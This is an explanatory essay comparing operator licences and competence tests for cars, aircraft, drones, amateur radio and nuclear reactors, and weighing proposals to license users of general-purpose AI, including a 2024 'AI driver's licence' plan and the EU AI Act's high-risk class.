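# Licences and competence tests for operating dangerous technology, from cars to general-purpose AI

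## How societies control who operates a dangerous machine, and how

An operator licence is permission that a person must have before operating a given technology. The law usually requires it, though a private provider can set the same condition for its own service. Nearly every country requires car drivers to hold one, and governments commonly require the same of airline pilots, amateur radio operators and the people at the controls of nuclear reactors. "Operator" here means the person who directs the machine while it is in use, rather than its maker or owner. Now that AI systems can write software, answer medical questions and carry out tasks for users, some people propose that those users should also have to show competence first.

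Societies usually combine licensing with two other tools for governing how people operate dangerous machines, and all three apply to cars. Standard controls are laid out the same way on every machine of a kind, so that skill learned on one carries over to another. Operating rules, such as speed limits, govern how anyone may use the machine, with or without a licence. Licensing determines who may use it at all, and commonly requires people to pass a competence test of their knowledge or skill first. Two other bodies of law also apply. Product regulation governs how makers must design and test a machine before sale, whoever ends up operating it, and liability is the duty to pay for harm after it happens.

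### Standard controls

Few drivers today could safely move a Ford Model T, which went on sale in 1908. In its owner's manual, Ford (1919) explained that the left pedal engaged low speed when pressed fully, neutral when held halfway, and high speed when released. The middle pedal was reverse and the right pedal was the brake. The driver controlled the engine's power by hand, using a small throttle lever under the right side of the steering wheel, and adjusted the timing of the spark with a matching lever on the left. To set off, the driver opened the throttle a little, held the left pedal halfway down, pushed a separate hand lever forward, pressed the pedal the rest of the way, and after 20 or 30 feet let it come back into high speed. Ford urged owners to practise until declutching and braking became "practically automatic". According to *Ford Model T Controls, 1912*, a catalogue note from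 The Henry Ford museum, all this was fairly easy by the standards of the day.

Drivers who changed cars could press the wrong pedal. Cadillac's Type 53 of 1916 had clutch, brake and accelerator pedals in that order from the left, and car historians generally accept it as the first car with the basic layout that drivers know now, according to The Autopian's *This 42-Year-Old Letter To A Computer Magazine Brings Up An Interesting Point*. The Model T's brake was its right-hand pedal, so a Model T driver who borrowed the Cadillac and pressed that pedal to stop would have sped up. Many drivers could have made that mistake, since about half the cars on American roads in 1925 were still Model Ts.

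The common pedal layout seems to have spread by imitation well before anyone wrote it into a rule. Car & Classic's *The First to Ever… Have ‘Conventional’ Pedals* credits the Austin 7, whose makers liked the Cadillac's arrangement, and says BMW built the car under licence while Japanese firms copied it without one. The order of the pedals became an international standard only with *Passenger cars* (1975), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The standards bodies of 28 countries approved it, while Australia's and Brazil's objected on technical grounds. Thirty-five parties now apply a United Nations regulation on the arrangement of foot controls, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2025). *Regulation No 121* (2016), from the UN's economic commission for Europe (UNECE), covers the position and labelling of hand controls and warning lights. A United States rule for automatic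 cars requires that neutral lie between forward and reverse, that "park" sit at the end next to reverse, and that the starter not work while the car is in gear. Its stated aim, in the text that FindLaw reproduces, is to make shifting errors less likely.

Some of the best early evidence that layout causes errors came from aviation. Paul Fitts, a psychologist, came to Wright Field, Ohio, in July 1945 to help set up a psychology branch in the military's Aero Medical Laboratory. In 1947 he and Richard Jones analysed 460 errors that pilots had made in operating aircraft controls, collected through interviews and written reports, as The Mobility Forum's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today’s Planes Safer* (2022) recounts. Such cases were usually called "pilot error", but Fitts and Jones sorted them by what the pilot's hand had done. The largest group was substitutions, in which a pilot took hold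 of one control thinking it was another. About a fifth of the errors involved the row of handles that govern engine power. Pilots had to move these handles in a set order, but few aircraft had them arranged in that order. Pilots also confused the flap lever with the wheel lever, a mistake that can drop an aircraft on its belly on the runway.

The men who made these mistakes were trained military pilots, so another examination would probably have caught few of them. A better remedy was to give pilots controls they could tell apart by touch, which conventional aircraft now have. The research method reveals the kinds of mistake that occur but not their rate per hour of flying. In a companion study of 270 mistakes in reading instruments, *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947), the investigators asked each pilot to describe an error in detail, so the results also depend on what pilots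 remembered and were willing to admit. *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989) applied the classification of errors to driving and computer use and found very similar control errors in both, although the part covering misread instruments applied less well.

Even drivers who have used the same pedal layout all their lives can still hit the accelerator when they want the brake. According to UN News' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for ‘pedal error’*, older drivers in Japan do so eight times as often as other generations, and seven out of eight cases in British crash data involve automatic cars. Governments chose product regulation rather than a new layout or a new test. The United Nations (2024) lists a regulation, in force since 23 June 2025, that sets rules for cars that detect an obstacle and hold back the sudden acceleration themselves.

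### Operating rules

Operating rules apply to everyone who uses a machine, whether or not they have passed a test. Britain had such rules before it had driving licences. According to the driving-course company PassMeFast, Parliament set a speed limit of 14 miles an hour for cars in 1896 and raised it in the Motor Car Act of 1903, which also introduced vehicle registration and the driving licence. The Highway Code, the official guide to using the road, followed in 1931. Some traffic rules, such as speed limits, reduce danger directly. Others, such as which side of the road to drive on, improve safety only because everyone follows the same rule.

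Most drunk drivers have passed a driving test, so preventing drink-driving takes a separate rule, and the form of that rule matters. Under older British law, a prosecutor had to prove that drink had left the driver unfit to drive, which had to be argued case by case. The Road Safety Act 1967 added an offence of driving with more than 80 milligrams of alcohol in 100 millilitres of blood, however well the person was driving, and police could screen for it at the roadside with a breath test. With a limit of this kind, the court does not have to judge the individual's skill, but the quantity being limited must track danger reasonably well and be easy to measure.

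### Licences came before tests

Paris began issuing driving licences in 1893, and France made tests mandatory nationwide in 1899, according to Country Life. Britain made licences compulsory in 1904 but did not require drivers to prove they could drive. Anyone over 17 could get a licence from the local council for five shillings and renew it each year. The licence was meant to identify vehicles and their drivers, according to Auto Express's history of the test.

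Britain introduced its driving test 31 years later, after the number of road deaths had alarmed the government. Road accidents killed 7,343 people in 1935, when the country had only 2.4 million vehicles, or about one death for every 330 vehicles, according to official statistics cited in Autocar's *Celebrating 80 years of the driving test*. The test was voluntary from 16 March 1935, to prevent a rush, and became compulsory on 1 June. Irwin Mitchell's *New Research Shows Over 70% Passed Test 10 Years Ago* (2015) notes that it applied only to people who had started driving on or after 1 April 1934, so most existing drivers never had to take it. The failure rate rose from about 7% in March 1935 to about 37% by late 1939. The *Road Traffic Act 1972* called the examination a "test of competence to drive". Britain added a separate theory test in 1996.

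American states moved from requiring licences to requiring examinations at very different speeds. Massachusetts and Missouri required licences from 1903 without a test, while Henry Ford got his first licence in 1919, aged 56, when Michigan began to issue them, according to Nix's *When was the first U.S. driver's license issued?* (2016). Rhode Island was the first state to require an examination, in 1908. Ten states and the District of Columbia introduced the licence and the examination in the same year, according to a federal table, *Year of First State Driver License Law and First Driver Examination* (1997). The other forty states introduced them in different years. The gap was more than a decade in nineteen of those states, including Missouri, where it was 49 years. South Dakota was the last state to introduce either requirement, with a licence in 1954 and an examination in 1959.

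Several states first regulated people who drove for a living. Massachusetts examined chauffeurs from 1907 and all other drivers from 1920, and New York, Oregon and Michigan had chauffeur laws before they licensed drivers in general. The modern American test covers knowledge of driving laws, eyesight and driving skill, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Driver Licensing*. We can't tell from these dates whether testing reduced crashes, because roads, cars and traffic all changed over the same decades.

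### Registration, certification and licensing

Britain's licence of 1904 and its licence of 1935 had the same name and did different things. The American economist Milton Friedman supplied terms for the difference. Friedman (1962), in *Capitalism and Freedom*, separated three grades of control:

- Registration obliges people to put their names on an official list if they engage in an activity. The authority cannot turn away anyone who is willing to sign.
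- Certification means that a government agency vouches for a person's skill but may not stop anyone else from doing the same work. In most American states of Friedman's day anybody could practise as an accountant, and only those who had passed an examination could use the title "certified public accountant".
- Licensing forbids the activity to everyone who lacks the licence, on pain of a fine or jail. To get one, a person must show competence or pass tests that are supposed to ensure it.

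On this scale the British licence began as something close to registration, with a minimum age attached, and the test turned it into licensing.

Friedman was writing about occupations, and he opposed licensing even for doctors. Supporters of licensing usually argued that customers cannot judge a doctor's or a plumber's skill. Friedman replied that certification solves this problem almost completely, because it gives people the information, and if they then choose someone without a certificate, that is their own business. He objected to licensing because members of a trade end up deciding who may enter it and use that power to keep competitors out. He also expected registration to lead to certification, and certification to licensing. Occupational licensing has spread. According to a Bureau of Labor Statistics review of a later book by the economist Morris Kleiner, nearly 30% of American workers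 need a licence, and Kleiner observes that the demand for regulation mostly comes from the occupation itself.

Friedman did take one argument for licensing seriously, that incompetent practitioners can harm people who aren't party to the transaction. His example was a physician who sets off an epidemic. The case for licensing drivers rests almost entirely on this kind of harm. A patient can choose a doctor with a certificate, but a pedestrian can't choose who drives past, so optional certificates for drivers wouldn't protect pedestrians. The same distinction matters for AI. A certificate or a warning may be enough for someone who follows a chatbot's bad advice about a tax return, because he mostly hurts himself, but someone who uses a model to break into a hospital's computers hurts people who never agreed to the risk.

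### What a licence can check

People who call for a licence may have any of several checks in mind. The simplest is whether applicants are who they claim to be, and Britain's first driving licence did little more than record the driver's identity. Age is nearly as easy to establish and serves as a rough substitute for maturity, though legislators have never agreed on a minimum. Pennsylvania set it at 18 in 1909, while Connecticut let 16-year-olds drive in 1921, according to Jalopnik's *It Took Over 50 Years For Driver's Licenses To Become Mandatory*. Competence is harder to check because it requires an examiner and a syllabus.

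Intent is the hardest of the four to assess. A driving test does not assess it, so someone who plans to drive a getaway car can still pass. Controls on weapons come closer, and Friedman himself accepted that registering gun shops might help keep firearms from people likely to use them for crime. But officials cannot observe what an applicant intends to do, so licensing authorities that care about intent have to rely on indirect evidence such as a criminal record, a referee, an employer or a stated purpose. Competence cannot serve as such evidence, since skill makes a person who means harm more dangerous.

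A licence is also useful after it is issued, because it makes the holder traceable and can be revoked. In Friedman's example, every taxi driver is on a list and displays a number in the cab, so a passenger who is assaulted need only remember the number. Revocation lets a court stop a drunk driver from driving legally without having to lock the person up, and it means every other driver has a licence to lose. A register with a power to strike people off could serve both purposes without a test, but both depend on somebody noticing the offence. A car starts for anyone who has the key, so the police generally learn that a driver has no licence only when they stop the car.

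### The question for AI

A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that can do many kinds of task and has no single intended use. People can use one through a company's online service, where the company can check users and turn them away. They can also download an open-weight model, whose files anyone can run on their own equipment, beyond its maker's control.

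Anyone who proposes a licence for using such models has to decide who would need it, what it would require and which models it would unlock. It could apply to every adult who uses a chatbot, only to people who rely on AI in work such as medicine, or only to those who want dual-use capabilities, meaning abilities that can be used to protect or to harm, such as finding flaws in software. An examiner could ask how models go wrong and how to check their answers, or could set a practical task. If the main concern were malice rather than clumsiness, checks on identity and purpose would replace the examination. The licence could unlock all models, only the most capable, only those that a company hosts, or only certain functions of a model that is otherwise open to everyone. A ten-minute quiz for a billion chatbot users and a background check for a few thousand security researchers could both be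 called an AI licence, but evidence in favour of one would help very little in judging the other.

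## How the rules differ between aircraft, drones, radio and nuclear reactors

Existing licences differ about as much as those two AI schemes would. In the United States, people who fly drones for fun take a free online test that nobody can fail. Applicants for a licence to run a nuclear reactor take a written examination, walk through the power station with an examiner and handle faults on a simulator, and the licence is valid only for that station. The requirements for aircraft pilots, commercial drone pilots and radio amateurs fall somewhere in between.

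### Aircraft pilots

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses American pilots in grades, from student up to airline transport pilot. The FAA's *Active Pilots Summary* (2026) lists 899,601 active pilots on 1 June 2026, including 379,663 students, 185,318 private pilots and 190,023 airline transport pilots.

*§ 61.109 Aeronautical experience*, in the US government's online code of regulations (eCFR), requires an applicant for a private pilot certificate in single-engine aeroplanes to log at least 40 hours of flying, including 20 with an instructor and 10 alone. The applicant must also take a written test before the flight test. The flight test begins with questions on the ground, and the applicant then flies set manoeuvres with an examiner, who judges them against numerical limits. In a steep turn, for instance, the applicant must stay within 100 feet of the starting altitude.

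Pilots qualify for kinds of aircraft, and sometimes for a single model. A class rating covers a broad group, such as single-engine aeroplanes that operate from land. Jets, and other aircraft heavier than 12,500 pounds, need a type rating, which covers one model or a family of closely related ones, so a captain who moves from a Boeing 737 to an Airbus A320 has to train and take a test again. The FAA also has special rules for a few small aircraft. The federal pilot regulations, *Part 61—Certification*, require anyone who commands a Robinson R-22, a light two-seat helicopter, to have either 200 hours in helicopters, including at least 50 in the R-22, or an alternative course of training. The required ground training covers hazards such as "mast bumping", in which the rotor hub strikes the mast that carries it.

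Private pilots also need a medical certificate, which lasts five years for people under 40 and two years for everyone else, though many can now use a simpler scheme and see their own doctor. The pilot certificate has no expiry date, but to keep using it a pilot must complete a flight review with an instructor every 24 months. Pilots may carry passengers only if they have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), holders of the recreational certificate who have fewer than 400 flight hours and have not commanded an aircraft for 180 days must also retrain until an instructor certifies that they are proficient. Only 49 Americans held the recreational certificate in June 2026.

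### Drone pilots

The FAA asks much less of people who fly small drones for work, under rules known as Part 107. They must be at least 16, understand English and pass a knowledge exam at an approved centre, according to the FAA's *Become a Certificated Remote Pilot*. The exam's subjects include airspace restrictions, weather, emergency procedures and flying at night. Applicants also undergo a security background check. The exam had 60 questions, a two-hour limit and a pass mark of 70%, according to the FAA's *UAG Sample Exam* (2016). Candidates need no documented training, according to the FAA's *UAS Pilot Testing, Certification and Responsibilities*, and no examiner watches them fly. More than 90% pass, by the FAA's count. Certificate holders must take a free online course every 24 months to stay current.

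By June 2026, 523,262 people held a remote pilot certificate. About as many held an American certificate to fly crewed aircraft, excluding students and the foreign-based pilots whom the FAA lists separately.

Hobbyists take a shorter test, the FAA's Recreational UAS Safety Test, or TRUST (UAS stands for unmanned aircraft system). Congress requires every recreational flyer to pass it. The FAA's *The Recreational UAS Safety Test (TRUST)* lists the organisations that give the test, which include colleges, drone schools and the Boy Scouts of America. It is free, and candidates can correct every wrong answer until they reach 100%. According to Know Before You Fly's *The Recreational UAS Safety Test (TRUST)*, it typically takes half an hour or less, and flyers take it only once unless they lose the certificate, of which the organisations keep no copy. Americans had received more than 1.25 million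 certificates by the end of 2025.

TRUST is in effect a short compulsory lesson. It can't stop an incompetent person from flying, and without records it can't help the police find one either. Other rules help the police find flyers. Hobbyists must register with the FAA if their drone weighs more than 0.55 pounds (250 grams), and a drone outside designated flying sites must broadcast its identity and location. The FAA has fully enforced the broadcast rule since March 2024.

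A wedding photographer and a hobbyist can fly the same drone over the same field, but only the photographer has to pass the harder exam. History explains this better than risk does, because people flew model aircraft for pleasure long before there was a drone industry, and Congress wrote an exception for these hobbyists.

The European Union grades its rules by the weight of the drone and its distance from people, whatever the purpose of the flight. For its "open" category of lower-risk flights, EASA's *Who issues the remote pilot competency certificate for the 'open' category*, from the EU's aviation safety agency, sets out these steps:

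- For a drone under 250 grams, the pilot needs no training or only has to read the manual.
- A drone under 900 grams that meets the EU's design class for that weight may fly near people, though not over crowds, and its pilot must complete an online course and exam.
- To fly a drone of up to 4 kilograms as close as 30 metres from bystanders, or 5 metres in a low-speed mode, the pilot must also practise alone, sign a declaration of having done so, and pass a second exam under supervision.
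- A drone of up to 25 kilograms needs only the first online exam, because it must stay 150 metres from bystanders and built-up areas.

The first EU drone exam has 40 questions and the second has 30, and both have a pass mark of 75%, according to EU Drone Port's *Free exam diagnostic*. Certificates last five years and every member state recognises them. EASA warns that illegal websites sell fake certificates.

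An exam can show that people know a rule, but not that they'll obey it. In 2025 the FAA fined drone operators and suspended or revoked licences for unsafe and unauthorised flights, including some near major sporting events and emergency crews. The operators whose licences were suspended or revoked had been required to learn the rules to get them. *Certified Isn't the Same as Competent*, in the trade publication Autonomy Global, raises the concern that a "troubling share" of certified drone pilots may lack the judgement to match their credentials. Enforcement cases can't show how large that share is, because they include only the people who were caught.

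Under the FAA's draft Part 108 rule, pilots would no longer need a traditional individual certificate for routine drone flights beyond their line of sight, such as deliveries (CSIS, *Beyond Line of Sight*). The company would train its own staff, and would have to employ a supervisor responsible for overall safety and coordinators to monitor individual flights. The final rule was due by 7 December 2026 and was still under federal review on 3 December (Ryan 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

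### Amateur radio

Radio amateurs, or "hams", talk to each other over the airwaves as a hobby, sometimes across oceans and with equipment they have built themselves. A badly set up transmitter can drown out other people's signals, so governments license the operators. The American licence lasts ten years and comes in three classes, Technician, General and Extra, according to *Do I need a license?* from ARRL, the national association of radio amateurs. Anyone except a representative of a foreign government may hold one.

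Applicants for the Technician amateur radio licence must correctly answer 26 of 35 multiple-choice questions on regulations, operating practice and basic electronics. The *No Nonsense Tech Study Guide* (2023) says that "just a little study" is enough. The licence allows full amateur use of frequencies above 30 megahertz and limited use of some lower bands, where signals travel further. The General exam has another 35 questions and the Extra exam has 50, and each class opens more of the lower bands. As with graduated licensing for new drivers, beginners start with limited privileges, but radio amateurs gain more by passing another exam, while young drivers gain them mostly by waiting. Volunteers run the exams, and the questions come from a published pool, so candidates can practise on the real ones.

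Applicants for the higher classes of American amateur radio licence once had to copy Morse code by ear, at up to 20 words a minute. An international treaty required Morse for the lower-frequency bands until 2003, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which issues the licences, dropped it from the last American exams in 2007. By then operators had long been able to use voice or digital transmission instead. Morse was the only practical skill tested, so since 2007 applicants have been able to qualify for every amateur privilege through multiple-choice exams alone.

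### Reactor operators

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the people who work the controls of American power reactors. According to its *Licensing Process for Operators*, the employer must first train the applicant and certify that he or she meets the required standards of education and experience. A doctor also examines the applicant. The applicant then takes a written test of 75 multiple-choice questions, with a pass mark of 80%, followed by an operating test. This involves walking through the plant with an examiner and working a simulator of its control room. Senior operators, who supervise the others, answer 25 more questions and take a harder operating test.

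The employer may write the exam for the NRC to approve, but the NRC (1998) decided to keep giving the simulator and walk-through tests itself. It considered them the most performance-based part of the exam, because examiners can watch how an applicant copes under normal and abnormal conditions. The written questions draw on a systematic analysis of what operators at each plant do, according to the regulation on FindLaw. This approach is difficult to apply to new reactors, whose first operators must take their exams before the plant starts up. The NRC acknowledges that it is hard to conduct a plant walk-through before the plant is built.

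A reactor operator's licence covers one facility and ends after six years or when the holder leaves the job. Operators have a medical exam every two years and take part in the plant's drug and alcohol testing. They also requalify in cycles of no more than 24 months, each with a comprehensive written exam and annual operating tests, under the rules reproduced by FindLaw.

Part of this strictness dates from the accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and reactor coolant drained out. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, because it showed the electrical signal sent to the valve, not the valve's position. The operators, who held NRC licences, misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. The simulator they had trained on could not reproduce the conditions they faced.

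President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician, to investigate. Its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* called inappropriate operator action the major factor in turning the incident into a serious accident. It attributed the operators' actions to poor training, unclear procedures, a failure to learn from earlier incidents and the design of the control room. The commission found that deficient training had left the operators "unprepared for the events that took place", and that the control room seemed to be a compromise among the utility, its parent company, the engineering firm and the reactor supplier. It thought these problems made such an accident "eventually inevitable", whoever was on shift. A year later, Congress's audit office, the GAO, reviewed eight investigations of the accident. Its report, *Three Mile Island*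 (1980), found that most of them agreed on a similar mix of causes, and that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time.

Fitts and Jones had reached a similar conclusion about cockpits in 1947. A licence can only be as good as the training behind it, and even trained operators need accurate instruments.

The NRC has loosened the individual licence requirement for operators of some future reactors. Its optional new rules, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. They create a category of plant whose design meets the safety criteria without anyone having to act in an emergency. Such plants can use "generally licensed" operators instead of individually licensed ones, as the law firm Perkins Coie explains. These operators still take exams, though the NRC's *10 CFR Part 53, Risk-Informed,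 Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* allows exam programmes to fit their smaller role.

### The systems side by side

| System | Who must qualify | What the test covers | Who examines | Renewal | Grounds for revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private pilot (US) | Anyone in command of a private flight, with a few lesser grades for simpler flying | Written knowledge, oral questions, flight test | Testing centre, then an FAA inspector or FAA-appointed examiner | No expiry; flight review every 24 months, plus medical and recent-flying rules | Breaking flight rules, false records, drug offences, failing a re-examination |
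| Commercial drone pilot (US, Part 107) | Anyone who flies a drone under 55 pounds for work | Written knowledge | Approved testing centre | Free online course every 24 months | Unsafe or unauthorised flights, false records, drug offences |
| Recreational drone flyer (US, TRUST) | Anyone who flies for fun | Basic safety and rules, with all answers correctable | Approved colleges, clubs and companies, online | None | None; the FAA can still fine the flyer |
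| Drone pilot (EU, open category) | Pilots of most drones of 250 grams or more | One or two written exams, depending on weight and distance from people | National aviation authority or a body it names | Every 5 years | Vary by country |
| Radio amateur (US) | Anyone who transmits on amateur bands without a licensed amateur in control | Written knowledge, in three classes | Volunteers | Every 10 years, without a new exam | False statements, wilful or repeated rule-breaking |
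| Reactor operator (US) | Anyone who works the controls of a power reactor, except at some new designs | Written knowledge, plant walk-through, simulator | The NRC, with a written paper that the employer may draft | Every 6 years, with an operating test every year | False statements, rule-breaking, hazardous conduct, drug offences |

### What goes with a strict test

Five features tend to go with a strict test: the machine can hurt bystanders, an examiner can watch the skill, the job is well defined, few people do it, and the machine is hard to get. Reactors have all five, so they are a poor guide to which feature matters most. A handful of licensing systems is also too small a sample to establish a statistical law.

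The EU's drone rules are the best evidence that test difficulty depends on the risk to bystanders, because they vary the test within one technology. A pilot needs a harder exam to fly a 4-kilogram drone 30 metres from strangers than to fly a 25-kilogram one far away from them. The regulators seem to care less about the power of the machine than about who is near it. Amateur radio doesn't fit this pattern well, because operators face up to three exams even though they rarely injure anybody and the harm to outsiders is mostly interference.

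Examiners can only set a practical test once somebody has worked out what the job consists of. Exam writers start from a list of the operator's duties for reactors and a list of manoeuvres for aeroplanes. Regulators don't always require a practical test, even when one is possible. The FAA doesn't make drone pilots take a flight test, though examiners could easily watch them fly. Testing half a million people would take a great many examiners, and a drone crash usually does less harm than an aeroplane crash.

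The United States has only a few thousand licensed reactor operators, so testing each one individually is affordable. Strict requirements may also limit the number of licence holders, since 40 hours of flying is expensive and presumably keeps the number of pilots down. Rules are easier to enforce when the machine is hard to obtain. Nobody can practise on a reactor at home, and the operator's employer controls access to it. Drones are sold in shops, and the TRUST safety test relies largely on owners' willingness to take it.

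Cars are an exception to the pattern because hundreds of millions of people drive and anyone with the money can buy a car. Governments still test drivers, but the test is less demanding than those for pilots. An adult can usually take it without logging a fixed number of driving hours, and most people who pass never take it again.

### Powerful things that anyone may use

An ordinary adult doesn't need a licence to use a table saw, a chainsaw or a welding torch. A table saw can cut off a finger, but the person injured is usually the user. The rules for such machines are stricter in workplaces, where accidents hurt employees who didn't choose the risk. For example, American employers have to train and evaluate forklift drivers, although the government doesn't test the drivers itself.

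Phones and Wi-Fi routers are radio transmitters, but their users take no exam because regulators approve the equipment before sale, and its power and frequencies stay within limits that the user can't easily change. Amateur radio operators may build and adjust their own transmitters and use much higher power, so regulators have to rely more on the operator's competence.

Computers are the clearest example of a dangerous technology that people can use without a licence. A skilled person with a computer and an internet connection can shut down a hospital on another continent. Governments made it a crime to break into other people's systems, but never required a test to own or program a computer. It's hard to see what such a test would have covered, because people use computers to write letters, run factories and play games, and no list of duties could cover every use.

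### General-purpose AI against the same list

The risk AI poses to bystanders depends on how it is used. Bad tax advice mostly hurts the person who asked for it, but a model running a business's payments unattended can hurt many others. Drones are similar in this respect, and the EU requires no test for some drone flights and two exams for others. But a drone's weight and its distance from people are easy to measure, while the purpose of a chatbot conversation is often unclear until it is well under way, and sometimes even afterwards.

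An examiner could test some of the skill by planting mistakes in a model's answers and counting how many the candidate catches, much as a simulator instructor introduces a fault. But the result could soon be out of date. Pilots need a type rating and regular reviews to fly a Boeing 737, even though the aircraft flies much the same from one year to the next. AI companies replace their models several times a year, and each new one may fail in different ways. A six-year licence like the reactor operator's would outlast many models, and a separate licence for each model, like a type rating, would require frequent exams. Morse code stayed in the American amateur radio exams for years after most operators had stopped needing it, and a test of how to word requests to a chatbot could become just as irrelevant within months.

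The requirement for a defined task is the hardest to apply to general-purpose AI. The NRC can list what an operator at a particular plant has to do, but nobody can write such a list for a tool that drafts contracts, debugs software and helps with homework. A list becomes possible when the use is narrow. For example, a hospital that uses a model to help read chest scans could work out which errors matter, test its radiologists on them and retest them when the model changes. That would be closer to extra training within an existing profession than to a general licence to use AI.

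A demanding test is harder to give to a large number of people. A billion chatbot users would be more than a thousand times the number of American pilots. Of the tests described here, TRUST is the easiest to copy on that scale, and it is designed so that everyone passes. A scheme for a few thousand specialists could use a much stricter test.

A company that hosts an AI model can control who uses it, much as a reactor's owner controls who enters the plant. An open-weight model is more like a drone that has already been sold, because its developer no longer controls who uses it. Unlike with a drone, though, nothing requires the model to broadcast who is using it.

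The two newest American rules raise a further difficulty for licensing each user. Part 108, if the FAA adopts it as drafted, will move responsibility from the pilot to the company that runs the flights, and Part 53 relaxes individual licensing where the reactor's design doesn't depend on human action. In both cases the person does less by hand, and regulators rely more on the organisation or the design, as they also do with driverless cars. A user who gives an AI system a goal and checks on it an hour later has a job more like that of Part 108's flight coordinator than a pilot's. The FAA's approach would make an employer responsible for that user's training and supervision, but a private person at home has no company to take on that responsibility.

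## The case for testing everyone who uses advanced AI

Some people want everyone who uses an advanced AI system, including private individuals, to take a course and pass an exam first, much as new drivers do.

The argument for testing everyone starts with harm to other people, which is the only argument for licensing that Friedman took seriously. A landlord who lets a model choose between tenants puts the applicants at risk, and they probably don't know about the model and couldn't object if they did. A son who asks a chatbot how much medicine to give his mother puts her at risk.

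Supporters of universal testing argue that voluntary training isn't enough, because people who don't understand a model usually can't tell that they don't. A learner driver who lets the clutch up too fast stalls the car and notices the mistake at once, but a beginner with a chatbot gets a fluent answer whether or not it is true. According to The Decision Lab's *Why do we feel so confident using generative AI*, people with only a vague idea of how a model works often treat fluency as a sign of accuracy, and accept an answer that sounds confident and matches their hopes. Some people who know little about AI avoid it even for safe tasks such as brainstorming, while others rely on it for decisions about health, money or law without asking a qualified person. A voluntary course would mostly attract people who already suspect they need one, so it would miss the overconfident.

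Supporters also think that users learn from experience too late. A user who has trusted one wrong dose will check the next one, but by then somebody is ill. A court can order compensation, but that doesn't undo the harm. In *AI Driver's Ed*, Pamela Rutledge writes that her daughter had a few months of driving lessons before she got the car keys at 16. Rutledge considers generative AI far more powerful than a car, and notes that most people use it without any lessons. Her essay offers rules for good users but doesn't propose a licence. People who want a licence go further because they doubt that the worst users would take optional lessons.

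This is a good argument for testing people who act on others' behalf and rarely find out that they were wrong. It is weaker for the many uses that affect only the user, such as practising Spanish. It also depends on whether a course would correct the overconfidence, which only experiments can show.

### The AI driver's licence

The fullest plan of this kind is a 2024 proposal for an "AI driver's licence". An international body such as ISO would write the requirements, and national governments would turn them into law. Independent organisations would teach the course, hold the exam and issue the licences, and governments would audit them. The course and exam would together take roughly five to twelve hours. Candidates could do everything online, including proving their identity, and those who passed could start using advanced systems straight away.

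Companies that offer advanced systems would have to check that each customer held a licence, and both company and customer would face penalties for breaking the rules. Proponents expect the check to be a small extra step in China, where companies already have to check users' names. They present the licence as one layer of protection among several and accept that it would not protect against a model that behaves dangerously even when used carefully.

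They chose an international body so that governments wouldn't each pay for their own syllabus and produce dozens of different ones. Medicine offers a precedent, as Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan and others have written an ISO standard for makers of medical devices into their laws. Speed is a bigger problem. ISO standardised the order of car pedals 59 years after Cadillac adopted it, and carmakers could wait that long because the pedals had stopped changing. An AI syllabus that arrived even three years late would describe models that hardly anyone still used.

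One critic objected that ISO would give China and Russia a vote on what software he could have. This objection isn't very strong, because each government could still decline to adopt the syllabus. He also predicted that committees and pressure groups would fill the exam with arbitrary rules, and that the licence would do more to suppress competition than to make AI safe. Friedman made a similar complaint about licensed trades, but chatbot users are not a trade and gain nothing by keeping newcomers out. Large AI companies might gain, because they could spread the cost of checking licences over more customers. The plan's proponents want somebody to study whether it would strengthen monopolies.

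Under the plan, independent issuers would have a conflict of interest. The plan's proponents expect the cheapest and most convenient licences to succeed, and they welcome this because people would get licensed quickly. But an issuer that fails many candidates would lose business to one that fails few. Audits could catch the worst issuers. It would be harder to stop candidates from cheating, since someone who takes a multiple-choice exam at home can ask a chatbot for the answers. A supervised exam would prevent most cheating but would cost more.

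The most questionable choice is to leave out background checks. The proponents compared their plan with Switzerland's firearm licence, which requires a background check but no safety training, and cited evidence that background checks in the United States are associated with a 15% lower homicide rate. They still rejected them for AI because they would cost more, take longer to introduce and make the licence less popular. Yet they name malicious use as one of the two risks the licence would reduce most, along with accidents and carelessness inside organisations. Like a driving test, a course on ethics and safety cannot detect bad intent, and an identity check would be enough to make users traceable.

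The proponents would also make the licence permanent because they saw no particular need for frequent renewal, though they allowed that a time limit might be wise if models changed quickly. When they wrote, the strongest models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Opus. Under a permanent licence, someone who had studied the weaknesses of those two could use every model released since, including agents that work for hours without supervision.

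### Which systems would need the licence

The plan takes its definition of "advanced" from the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, which dates from 2024. People would need a licence to use any system the Act classes as "high-risk". That class covers AI that performs a safety function in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for listed sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring borrowers and marking exams.

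Whether a system is "high-risk" therefore depends mainly on what its provider, the company behind it, intends it to be used for. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an edition of the Act with this year's changes marked, defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents.

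General-purpose models fit this scheme badly because they have no single intended purpose. Suppose a company offers a chatbot for everyday help. The chatbot isn't in the high-risk class, so its users would need no licence. A recruiter then sets it up to rank fifty applicants, which is one of the listed uses. Under the Act, anyone who changes a general-purpose system's purpose in this way takes on the provider's legal duties. That may be a sensible way to divide responsibility between companies, but it doesn't help the chatbot company decide whom to ask for a licence, because the company would have to know what each customer was about to do.

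A licence requirement based on the high-risk class would also apply to some of the wrong people. A bank clerk who uses a simple program to score loan applications would need a licence, but someone who asks the world's most capable chatbot to find a way into a hospital's computers would not, because no provider lists hacking as an intended purpose of its product.

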